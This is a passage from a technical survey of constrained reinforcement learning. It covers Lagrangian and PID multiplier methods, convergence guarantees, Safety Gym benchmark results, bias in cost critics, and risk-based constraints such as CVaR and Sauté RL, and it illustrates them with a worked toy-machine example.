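The proportional term raises λ as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and drops to zero as soon as the policy returns to it. The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit. If J_C goes from 1.5 to 1.8 in one update, K_D = 1 adds 0.3 to λ before any violation. This term is zero when the cost is falling, so it does not slow the return to the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost stays at the limit, where λ has to remain at 11/9.

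Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term damps the oscillation in proportion to K_P and the square of the cost gradient. Without this term, the machine has no damping near the optimum, because the curvature of the reward exactly cancels λ* times the curvature of the cost. With K_P = 1 and the same step sizes as before, each cycle is about 6 per cent as wide as the previous one. Stooke and colleagues' analysis covers continuous time and equality constraints, and they leave a more rigorous treatment to later work.

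They tested the rule in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. Ordinary multiplier updates made the cost oscillate or overshoot in most environments, and adding the proportional term removed most of this behavior. A large enough K_I alone also removed the cost oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With the proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the results depended much less on K_I.

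*Saute RL* (2022) reports a less favourable comparison, with no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method built on a trust region, even after considerable tuning. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on a robot-arm task called Reacher. The two results may be compatible if PID's main advantage is that it needs less careful tuning.

Stooke and colleagues also made the constants easier to transfer between tasks by multiplying the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. For the machine, this ratio is 11/9, so the break-even multiplier becomes 1. With this scaling, training on a navigation task was almost identical when they multiplied all the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

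### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

Damping makes a good final policy more likely but does not guarantee one. Guaranteeing the last iterate, the policy the learner has when training stops, requires some way to break the tie at λ*. Ding and colleagues do this by treating the CMDP as a game in which the policy maximizes the Lagrangian and the multiplier minimizes it. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) had used a similar game to extend Q-learning, a standard way of learning action values, to constrained problems, and reported convergence to optimal stationary policies. Existing results for games do not cover the policy-gradient version, partly because the best constrained policy depends on the starting state.

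The regularised method of Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD, adds an entropy bonus with weight τ for the policy and a quadratic term, τλ²/2, for the multiplier. The entropy bonus makes the best policy change smoothly with λ, as we saw when it broke the machine's tie. The quadratic term turns the multiplier step into

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

with λ kept between zero and an upper bound. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks λ slightly at every update, which damps the cycle. With suitable step sizes, the policy and the multiplier converge together to a unique pair, even though both move at the same speed. Ding and colleagues believe that theirs was the first proof for such a method to give a rate of convergence for the last policy.

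The drawback is that the final policy exceeds the limit by τλ, because λ stops changing when J_C − d = τλ. For the machine with τ = 0.1, the method settles at p = 0.593 and λ = 1.05, with a cost of 2.105. With τ = 0.01, the excess falls to about 0.012, but convergence is slower. The engineer can also train with a tighter limit. With d set to 1.89 and τ kept at 0.1, the final policy has p = 5/9 and a cost of 2.00. Ding and colleagues recommend such a margin when no violation is acceptable.

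They also propose an optimistic method, OPG-PD, which needs no bonus. Each update takes a trial step, then repeats the step using the gradient at the trial point, so it no longer follows an outdated direction. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per update. However, Lu and colleagues note that this result depends on problem-specific constants, which can be arbitrarily large.

### The augmented Lagrangian

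In their paper of May 2026, Lu and colleagues break the tie with a quadratic penalty on the violation itself. For a fixed λ and a penalty strength β, the learner maximises

J_R − (β/2) max(0, J_C − d + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β)

which is the augmented Lagrangian, a classic tool of constrained optimisation. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(λ/2, λ + (β/2)(J_C − d))

The lower bound of λ/2 prevents a single very cheap policy from wiping out the price.

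For the machine, the penalised problem now has a single best cost, J_C = 2 + (11/9 − λ)/β, as long as some policy can reach it. With β = 2 and λ starting at 0, the first four policies have costs of 2.61, 2.31, 2.15 and 2.08, and the eighth has a cost of 2.005. The error in λ halves with each update, and neither λ nor the cost oscillates. But every policy along the way exceeds the limit, so stopping early gives an infeasible policy.

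Solving each penalised problem takes more work than with an ordinary Lagrangian. The penalty per unit of cost is max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)), which depends on the cost of the policy that the learner is trying to find. The penalised reward therefore changes with the policy, and the Bellman optimality equation does not apply directly. Lu and colleagues instead adjust the action probabilities in each state in the direction of the current action values, then project them back so that they sum to 1.

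This makes the method slow in theory. It needs on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates to bring the reward shortfall and the violation below ε. It must solve the t-th penalised problem to an accuracy of about 1/t², which takes on the order of t² policy steps. The total number of policy steps therefore grows as the cube of the number of multiplier updates, or on the order of 1/ε⁶.

### How the guarantees compare

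The proof of May 2026 also assumes coverage, meaning that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The machine does not meet this assumption because every run starts in S. An engineer could start some training runs in H, but that may change which policies are feasible. The bound grows as the smallest starting probability shrinks.

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues removed this assumption. They started from a nested dual method that Ying and colleagues published in 2022, in which the learner solves an entropy-regularised MDP almost completely before each multiplier update. Another predecessor, by Müller and colleagues (2024), needs neither coverage nor nesting but applies only to finite horizons. For models with a separate probability for each state and action, the guarantees for a single final policy are as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors in the powers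 of 1/ε:

| Method | Cost limits | Policy-gradient evaluations for error ε | Coverage needed | Inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dual method, 2022 | several | 1/ε² | yes | yes |
| RPG-PD, 2023 | one | 1/ε⁶ | yes | no |
| OPG-PD, 2023 | one | ln(1/ε), with possibly unbounded constants | yes | no |
| Finite-horizon method, 2024 | several | 1/ε¹⁰ | no | no |
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | several | 1/ε⁶ | yes | yes |
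| Dual descent, October 2026 | several | 1/ε² | no | yes |
| Single-loop version, October 2026 | several | 1/ε^3.5 | no | no |

The column for cost limits is partly in dispute. Ding and colleagues state their theorems for one limit and write that the theory extends readily to several. Lu and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues with a result for one limit only, and the May paper cites Müller and colleagues for this restriction.

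At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is ten thousand, 1/ε^3.5 is ten million and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion. These growth rates don't predict training time, because they omit constants that depend on the number of limits, the slack and the discount factor. One quantity in the October analysis contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 for the machine, where γ = 0.9, and a million at γ = 0.99.

### Where the October rates come from

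The nested method sets the entropy weight and the shrinkage of λ proportional to ε, so the bias they cause is also about ε. With so little entropy, the best policy changes sharply with λ, and multiplier steps must be of order ε to avoid overshooting. Each update then removes a fraction of about ε² of the remaining error, the product of the shrinkage and the step size, so the method needs about 1/ε² updates. Each update takes only about ln(1/ε) policy steps, because the natural policy gradient solves an entropy-regularised MDP quickly.

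The single-loop version takes one policy step per multiplier step, which makes it a primal-dual method in the usual sense. The policy lags behind the best policy for the current λ, so its J_C − d gives a slightly wrong direction for the multiplier. Moving λ more slowly reduces the lag. In general, the proof requires multiplier step sizes of order ε⁴, which gives a total of order 1/ε⁵ iterations.

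This improves to 1/ε^3.5 if the learner first solves the penalised problem accurately for the initial λ, so that the policy starts close to its target. Near the target, one policy step squares the remaining error, up to a constant factor, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. The policy's lag behind its target then stays small enough to allow multiplier steps of order ε^2.5. With K policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for two steps and 2.375 for three, and approaches the nested method's exponent as K grows.

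After the loop ends, the algorithm keeps only the final λ and solves the penalised problem for it once more, using about ln(1/ε) further policy steps. The guarantee applies to the single randomised policy this produces, not to the policy the loop was running when it stopped.

### Exact values, sampled values and approximations

The main October theorems assume that the learner knows the action values and J_C of each policy exactly. Errors in these values cause errors in the multiplier that more updates do not remove. For the machine, estimating J_C to within a standard error of 0.01 took about 4,500 runs. Collecting that many runs for each of ten million updates would be infeasible on real equipment.

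*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) counts the runs themselves. It covers finite-horizon problems with several limits, where the learner does not know the transition probabilities and must explore. The critic adds a bonus to the estimated values of actions it has little data on, so the policy tries them. The method regularises both the policy and the multiplier, as Ding and colleagues do.

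For small models, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed from the order of 1/ε¹⁴, which they derive from the analysis of Müller and colleagues, to 1/ε⁶. The improvement comes mainly from a fixed upper bound on λ. In the earlier analysis, this bound grows as ε shrinks, which requires much weaker regularisation. The better rate also depends on reusing all past data. If the learner evaluates each policy only on fresh runs, their bound is 1/ε¹⁰, even when the learner can represent every policy update exactly. No method can do better than 1/ε², so a large gap remains. With a linear critic and exact policy updates, the bound for reused data also grows with the sixteenth power of the episode length, so it is too large to use for planning a real experiment.

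When the model is large, all of these methods need some way to share information between states. The October paper extends the single-loop rate of 1/ε^3.5 to log-linear policies, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The features must reproduce the action values to within about ε⁴ in every state, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. The learner fits the values on a small, fixed set of states and actions whose features represent all the others, so it does not need the coverage assumption. The May paper has a bound of 1/ε⁶ for the same class of policies but requires a fitting error of about ε¹⁶. The two papers measure this error differently, so the exponents are not directly comparable, but 0.1¹⁶ is at the limit of precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

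Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) reached 1/ε⁴ for a single limit and a broader class of policies. But their proof requires the Fisher matrix to stay safely invertible, and Lu and colleagues point out that log-linear policies do not meet this condition.

None of these guarantees covers the deep networks that most practitioners use. The May paper tested its method with such networks on Safety Gymnasium, where it performed about as well as CPO and PPO-Lag, an ordinary primal-dual method without a last-iterate guarantee. PPO-Lag also performed about as well as the paper's method on the cliff grid with log-linear policies. The October paper reports experiments only on small problems with exact tables, where its single-loop method converged without oscillating after a search over settings for every method compared.

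## Do trained policies stay under the threshold, and how accurate are their cost estimates?

Most convergence proofs for primal-dual methods assume exact values, and CPO's worst-case bound is too loose to rule out large violations, so only experiments can show whether a trained neural network stays within its cost limit. In them, many policies end close to the limit, and some end well over it. One suspected reason is that cost critics tend to underestimate the cumulative cost.

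### How a benchmark tests a limit

Many recent papers use Safety Gymnasium. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal (Goal), press the right one of four buttons (Button) or push an object to a goal (Push) while avoiding hazard zones and other obstacles. The Point robot can turn on the spot, but the Car has to steer with two driven wheels, so it is harder to control. In the velocity tasks, a robot such as the ant or the humanoid earns reward for moving forwards but must stay below a set speed.

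The cost is usually 1 for a step on which the robot touches a hazard or goes too fast, and 0 otherwise. With the usual limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, a policy may incur a cost on 2.5 per cent of steps on average. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still touch a hazard in every episode.

A low cost can also mean that the robot has not learned the task. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that none of the earlier methods they tested could make the humanoid walk fast enough to reach the speed limit. Those methods had costs close to zero only because the humanoid was too slow.

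A benchmark can measure the cost of the final policy or the total cost of all the episodes used to train it. Suppose one method has a cost of 100 per episode for the first 2,000 episodes and 20 for the next 8,000, while another has a cost of 24 per episode throughout. The first method produces the safer final policy, but its total cost over training is 360,000, compared with 240,000 for the second. The extra cost during training does no harm in a simulator, but it matters if the policy is trained in a real factory.

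With on-policy methods, the training episodes also measure the current policy's cost. Off-policy methods can reuse old data, and they may collect new data with a policy that explores more than the one they will deploy. Their training and test costs can differ considerably, so both need reporting.

### Safety Gym and CPO

Until 2019, researchers tested safe exploration on different tasks and compared results in different ways. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) offered a common set of tasks. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe 18 main environments and nine simpler ones for debugging. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

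They recommend three scores: the final policy's reward, whether the final policy meets the limit, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. In the example above, with episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rates are 0.036 and 0.024. The cost rate includes costs that the limit allows, unlike the cost regret that Milosevic and colleagues used later.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, TRPO and PPO, each run with and without a learned Lagrange multiplier. They were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. Achiam, one of those colleagues, was also the first author of the CPO paper, which had reported that CPO followed the limit more closely than a primal-dual method.

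The 2019 results undermine any general claim that CPO is better at meeting limits, but they do not strictly contradict the 2017 results. The 2017 experiments were much narrower and mostly tracked the shaped cost. Safety Gym has more tasks, and its random layouts probably make future costs harder to predict.

One possible explanation is that CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it does not correct for repeated prediction errors. Suppose each update of the machine's policy leaves the cost 0.3 higher than the surrogate predicts. If CPO targets a predicted cost of 2, the actual cost will be 2.3 every time. An ordinary multiplier would keep rising as long as the measured cost stayed above 2.

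### Results since Safety Gym

Later comparisons are also mixed. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, CSPO met the limit on every task, but IPO and C-TRPO did not. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained five on-policy methods for 5 million steps each, and none met the limit on every task.

Li and colleagues found that on-policy methods kept to the cost limit on their navigation tasks but earned much less reward than off-policy ones. They also cite results from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, in which off-policy methods struggled to meet cost limits both during and after training. Off-policy methods need far fewer steps of experience, which matters when a real robot has to collect them.

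Most published figures are averages over several training runs, so they can hide individual failures. If two runs end with costs of 10 and 35, the average of 22.5 is within the limit, but the policy with a cost of 35 is not.

### Why estimated costs tend to be too low

A learner that picks actions because they look cheap will tend to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost value of 2, and the critic's error for each is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average. But the lower of the two is 1.8 unless both errors are positive, so it averages

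0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 1.9.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in 1993. With rewards, the learner picks the highest estimate, so values come out too high rather than too low.

Bootstrapping then spreads the error from state to state. If the learner faces such a choice in every state, the bias B satisfies B = γ(B − 0.1), so

B = −0.1γ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the bias is −0.9, so the critic's estimate for a true cost of 2 is 1.1. At γ = 0.99 the bias is −9.9.

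The bias is much smaller if one action has a clearly lower cost value. For the machine at p = 5/9, the cost values of slow and fast are 1.8 and 2.16. With the same errors as before, the lower of the two estimates averages 1.79, which is 0.01 below the true minimum.

Policy updates in actor-critic methods have a similar effect to taking a minimum, though these methods do not usually calculate one. When the multiplier is above zero, each update makes actions with a low estimated cost more likely, including those whose estimate is low only because of an error. If the policy stayed fixed, the critic could still be wrong, but no update would favour the actions whose cost it underestimates.

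### Measuring the bias

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. During training, they compared the critics' estimates for various states with true values, calculated by averaging the discounted costs of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. An average over that many episodes is quite precise, and for the machine its standard error would be about 0.02. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

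Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near states that have proved dangerous. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory. If l is the distance to a stored state, the similarity is

0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

and the extra cost is the square root of the ten similarities added together. Before normalisation, it is 3.16 for a state identical to all ten, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and 0.10 at a distance of 1. The robot therefore gets a warning before it reaches the hazard, whereas the original binary cost is zero until contact.

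MICE multiplies the extra cost by a weight that it adjusts during training. It raises the weight when the critic's estimate is below the cost of recorded runs and lowers it when the estimate is above. It also multiplies the extra cost by γⁿ after n updates, so the extra cost fades away. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but only for a finite model with a separate table entry for every state and action. A neural network's estimates may still be wrong after the extra cost has gone.

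MICE was added to both CPO and the PID method and tested on four navigation and four velocity tasks, with 10 million steps, six seeds and a cost limit of 25. The critic's bias moved close to zero. MICE had far fewer violations than the earlier methods, with similar or better reward, and its average cost on the velocity tasks stayed within the limit throughout training.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a simpler constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. It therefore seems to matter where the critic raises its estimates. A constant added to the cost of every step leaves the advantages unchanged and only tightens the limit. For the machine, an extra 0.1 per step has the same effect as reducing d from 2 to 1.

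### Using several critics

Underestimation is a more direct problem for off-policy methods, because many of them use the critic's estimate to update the multiplier as well as the policy. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic can be inaccurate and still useful if it ranks actions correctly. With a cost critic, the method also has to compare the estimate with a fixed threshold. If the true cost is slightly over the threshold and the estimate is slightly under it, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

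Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which combines the off-policy algorithm SAC with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. They compared its estimates with averages over 100 episodes and found severe underestimation along with frequent violations. Their own method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different initial weights. Instead of a single estimate, it uses an upper confidence bound:

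average of the critics + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose four critics estimate the machine's cost at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Their average is 1.9, which is within the limit, and their standard deviation is 0.22. With k = 0.5, the bound is 2.01, which exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. As the critics get more data and their estimates converge, the bound approaches the average and the policy can use more of its budget.

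This only works if the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. If all four estimated 1.8 when the true cost was 2.2, the bound would also be 1.8. Something like this may have happened on the harder Point Button task, where the bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, which make the values hard to learn.

CAL also uses an augmented Lagrangian to reduce oscillation. The main experiments used four critics for velocity tasks and six for navigation, with k = 0.5 on all tasks but one. CAL matched the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer steps and fewer violations during training. Setting k = 0 led to many more violations, and the final policies for two of the Button tasks exceeded the limit. Setting k too high made the policy safer but could reduce its reward.

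Most of CAL's results come from simulators, but Wu and colleagues also tested it on a commercial advertising platform. The policy bid for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment, and could change only once a week. It aimed to maximise total advertiser payments while meeting those targets. In the fourth week, CAL missed the targets in 17.3 per cent of cases, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 per cent for the other four methods, and its total payments were more than twice those of any other method.

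### Limiting exploration as well

Even with a more accurate critic, training costs can be high if the learner deliberately explores dangerous actions. Li and colleagues' March 2026 method, COX-Q, therefore limits exploration too. Like earlier optimistic methods, it shifts the robot's actions towards those that might earn more reward than the critics currently estimate. If the estimated cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward only as far as the predicted cost stays within the limit. If the estimate is already over the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward. It also reduces the maximum shift when the cost in recent data is too high.

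COX-Q uses five critics to estimate the distribution of the cumulative cost. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles, and COX-Q pools them and discards some of the lowest. If the pooled values were 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, discarding one zero would raise their average from 2 to 2.5.

On four velocity tasks with binary costs, COX-Q's test cost quickly fell almost to zero, and its training cost stayed near or below the limit. This limit is 5 per episode in the main text but 25 in the appendix's table of settings. Optimistic exploration without the cost controls led to higher training costs.

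On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, restricting exploration made little difference. Reward and cost pulled the actions in conflicting directions in fewer than 10 per cent of early steps. All the methods underestimated the cost and exceeded the limit early in training. Li and colleagues conclude that, when costs are sparse, biased cost estimates are a bigger obstacle than how the robot explores. COX-Q's bias later approached zero, and its training and test costs ended below the limit.

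They also trained a simulated car in three traffic scenarios. Each collision, departure from the road or serious rule violation had a cost of 10, and a test episode timed out if the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds. ORAC is an earlier method with optimistic exploration but no limit on training cost, and here it used COX-Q's type of critic. The table adds up the three kinds of unsafe outcome in 2,000 test episodes:

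| Scenario | Measure | PPO with PID | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe tests | 430 | 196 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Unsafe tests | 214 | 53 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
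| T-junction | Unsafe tests | 289 | 81 | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q was about as safe as ORAC in the overtaking tests, but ORAC's car failed to reach its goal in 44 per cent of them. At the intersection, CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training, but COX-Q's final policy was the safest. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences, such as 14 against 19, may be due to chance.

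No method came close to the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows two unsafe episodes in 2,000 tests. COX-Q's best result was seven times the limit, and its result in overtaking was about 50 times the limit. Li and colleagues chose a limit near zero to push the cost as low as possible, and did not expect the policies to meet it during training.

### Does the bias cause the violations?

If an off-policy method updates λ from its critic, the critic's bias can directly cause violations. Suppose the machine's critic underestimates J_C by 0.5. The multiplier stops rising when the estimate reaches 2, but the true cost is then 2.5 and p is 0.74 instead of 0.56. The policy would stay there however long training lasted.

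The case is weaker for on-policy methods such as CPO and PID Lagrangian, which can measure J_C from recorded episodes. If the critic underestimates the cost by 0.5 in every state, the advantages do not change, and the multiplier still responds to the true cost. The bias does harm if it differs between states. For example, if the critic assigned the same value to both of the machine's states, no multiplier could slow the machine down using one-step advantages. MICE targets this kind of error by raising the estimates mainly near known hazards.

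Bias and violations can also occur together for other reasons. Gao and colleagues note that underestimation is most likely while a policy is over the limit, because its updates are then meant to reduce cost. So violations may cause some of the bias. A critic that learns more slowly than the policy changes will also underestimate the cost whenever the cost is rising, even if actions are not selected for their low estimated cost.

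The experiments with pessimistic critics do not fully separate these explanations. Raising the estimates effectively tightens the limit on true cost, so violations should become rarer even if the original estimates were unbiased. A fairer comparison would give an uncorrected method a tighter limit, chosen so that both methods had the same effective limit on true cost. The test that replaced MICE's extra cost with constants comes closest to this comparison, and it suggests that more accurate estimates near hazards help beyond the extra caution.

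Violations can also have causes other than bias. When Wu and colleagues removed the augmented Lagrangian from CAL but kept the upper confidence bound, its cost oscillated severely and the policy often exceeded the limit.

### The price of a pessimistic critic

Overestimating the cost makes a policy safer but leaves part of the budget unused. If the machine's critic overestimates J_C by 0.5, the policy settles at a true cost of 1.5 and earns 11.83 instead of 12.44. The loss is the bias times the multiplier λ*, or 0.5 × 11/9 ≈ 0.61, so overestimation loses the most reward where allowing slightly more cost would increase reward a lot.

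Overestimating cost can also stop the policy from learning. A robot that avoids an area because it overestimates the cost there collects no data from that area, so it may never find out that the area is safe. Li and colleagues found that discarding too many low quantiles could suppress learning on the navigation tasks, where both costs and large rewards are rare. For those tasks, they kept all the quantiles and guided the policy with an estimate based on the higher-cost outcomes.

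The right amount of pessimism depends on the form of the cost. In their velocity tasks, Wu and colleagues used the robot's speed as the cost, so every step provided information, and they usually trained CAL's critics 20 times per step. Li and colleagues used binary costs and found that training this often quickly made CAL too cautious, so they trained the critics once per step instead. Their comparison therefore doesn't test CAL with its original settings.

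Pessimism is harder to avoid when a robot learns from a fixed dataset, because it cannot try an action to check the action's estimated cost. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this setting called DRCORL, which uses a pessimistic cost critic and keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data.

### Discounted estimates and undiscounted scores

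A policy trained with a perfectly accurate critic can still fail the benchmark, because most critics estimate discounted costs while the benchmark sums each episode's costs without discounting. Li and colleagues convert the limit by assuming that costs are spread evenly over the episode, so at γ = 0.975 their navigation limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes a discounted limit of 1.0.

CAL and COX-Q then compare this limit with the average of Q_C over states sampled from stored data, and not with its value at the start of an episode. The timing of the costs affects these two quantities in opposite ways. If the stored data come from complete episodes of 1,000 steps under the current policy, the figures for a total cost of 25 at γ = 0.99 are:

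| When the costs occur | Episode total | Discounted from the start | Averaged over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| Evenly | 25 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Last 25 steps | 25 | 0.001 | 2.5 |

The average over all steps gives little weight to early costs, because few steps come before them. A policy that incurred a cost on each of the first 79 steps and none afterwards would have an average of 2.48, so it would appear to meet the converted limit of 2.5. Its episode total, however, would be more than three times the episode limit.

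For the machine, a limit of 2 on this average would also change the optimal policy. Over a long run, the average of V_C over all steps equals the average cost per step divided by 1 − γ, so the limit allows an average cost of 0.2 per step. The coin-tossing policy, p = 0.5, costs exactly that much, and p = 5/9 costs more.

A learner can avoid part of this mismatch by updating λ from the undiscounted cost of recent test episodes, much as RCPO updates it from the measured average torque. λ then depends on the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The critic still guides the policy using discounted costs, so it may underweight harm that an action causes hundreds of steps later.

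## What does a limit on expected cost leave unprotected?

Suppose two policies each have an expected cumulative cost of 2. The steady policy costs 2 in every run. The risky policy costs nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and 200 in the remaining one. Both are feasible under d = 2, and estimating J_C more accurately would not help distinguish them.

The limit on expected cost still offers some protection. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a policy with J_C ≤ 2 has probability at most 2/x of reaching a cumulative cost of x in a run. For a cost of 200, the bound is one run in a hundred, which is exactly the risky policy's rate.

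### Stricter limits

Let C be the total cost of a single run and ℓ the most that a run should cost. A chance constraint requires the probability that C exceeds ℓ to be at most some small ε. For ε = 0.05, the equivalent quantile constraint requires the 95 per cent quantile of C to be at most ℓ. This quantile, called value-at-risk in finance, is the smallest number that C does not exceed in at least 95 per cent of runs.

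Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs. An almost-sure constraint requires every run to stay within ℓ, except for a set of runs with probability zero. With ℓ = 2, the constraints give these verdicts:

| Constraint | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 2 | 2: allowed | 2: allowed |
| At most 5% of runs above 2 | 0%: allowed | 1%: allowed |
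| At most 0.5% of runs above 2 | 0%: allowed | 1%: forbidden |
| Worst 5% of runs average at most 2 | 2: allowed | 40: forbidden |
| Every run at most 2 | allowed | forbidden |

The 5 per cent chance constraint allows the risky policy, and would still allow it if the bad run cost two million. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, therefore recommend chance constraints mainly for well-defined failures, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. CVaR is more suitable when the size of the loss matters too.

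### A budget for every run

If every run of the machine must cost at most 2, the only feasible stationary policy is "always slow", which earns 10. Under any other stationary policy, the machine will sometimes jam at steps 1, 3 and 5, which costs 2.22. A policy with memory can earn more by running the machine fast until the second jam and slow afterwards. This costs at most 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.63 in any run and earns 11.74 on average. The best policy under the limit on expected cost earns 12.44.

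Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, find such policies by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

The learner receives the usual reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, a penalty of −n replaces that reward at every step. The limit is now part of the reward, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with states (s, z), and the Bellman optimality equation holds again.

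For the machine, z is 1.36 after a jam at step 1 and 0.57 after another at step 3. A third jam immediately afterwards would make z negative. If the operator instead runs the machine slowly for five steps, z rises to 0.96 because later costs count for less, and the operator can run it fast again. Unlike the promised budget under an expected limit, z cannot include budget left unspent in luckier runs.

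Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty n grows, the optimal values converge to those for an infinite penalty. A policy that is optimal for the infinite penalty and has a finite expected loss also solves the almost-sure problem. In practice, n can't be too large. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, raising n to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this rise to numerical problems.

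Because the method only changes the environment, it works with existing algorithms. Sootla and colleagues tested it on a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30. With the modified environment, PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within budget in every test run, but CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the three algorithms did not. Each policy had 100 test runs, and 100 runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 3 per cent. The results therefore don't establish that the method achieves its aim of keeping policies within budget almost surely.

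Even in a deterministic environment, a policy can meet a cost limit on average while some runs have high costs. On the double pendulum, CPO and Lagrangian TRPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied greatly between runs. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, the modified TRPO exceeded the limit in only a few runs, while CPO and Lagrangian TRPO exceeded it regularly but earned more reward on average. Most of the modified TRPO's runs earned as much reward as Lagrangian TRPO's, but a few very cautious runs lowered its average.

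Including z in the state also lets one policy work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets from 5 to 100, and it stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining. However, the larger state space may require more data, and the method provides no protection during training.

The extra variable also makes exact planning hard, because the number of different running totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies budgets that must hold at every moment of a run. This is stricter than limiting the final total if costs can be negative, as with a battery that runs flat and later recharges. The paper proves that computing even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general, apart from trivial cases. If the budget may be exceeded by a small ε, rounding the totals gives a polynomial-time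 method. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* extends its rounding approach to almost-sure and anytime limits.

### Limiting the probability of a bad run

No Bellman equation can compute a quantile of the cumulative cost from the quantiles of the next states alone. Suppose a step leads with equal probability to a safe state, where later cost is always 0, or to a dangerous one, where it is 10 with probability q and otherwise 0. If q is 0.06, the dangerous state's 95 per cent quantile is 10, but the overall quantile is 0 because only 3 per cent of all runs cost anything. If q is 0.2, the dangerous state's quantile is still 10, but the overall quantile rises to 10 because 10 per cent of all runs now have a cost.

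Including the running total in the state solves this problem as well. We can then assign a cost of 1 when the total first exceeds ℓ and 0 at every other step. The expected undiscounted sum of these costs is the probability that the total exceeds ℓ, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit of ε on expected cost in a larger model. Planning with deterministic policies is still NP-hard. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives an efficient approximation for finite horizons when each state leads only to nearby states.

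For learning, the difficulty is that the charge is 1 in very few runs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gradient of the quantile directly. If F(x) is the probability that C is at most x, f is its density and q is the quantile, then

∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q).

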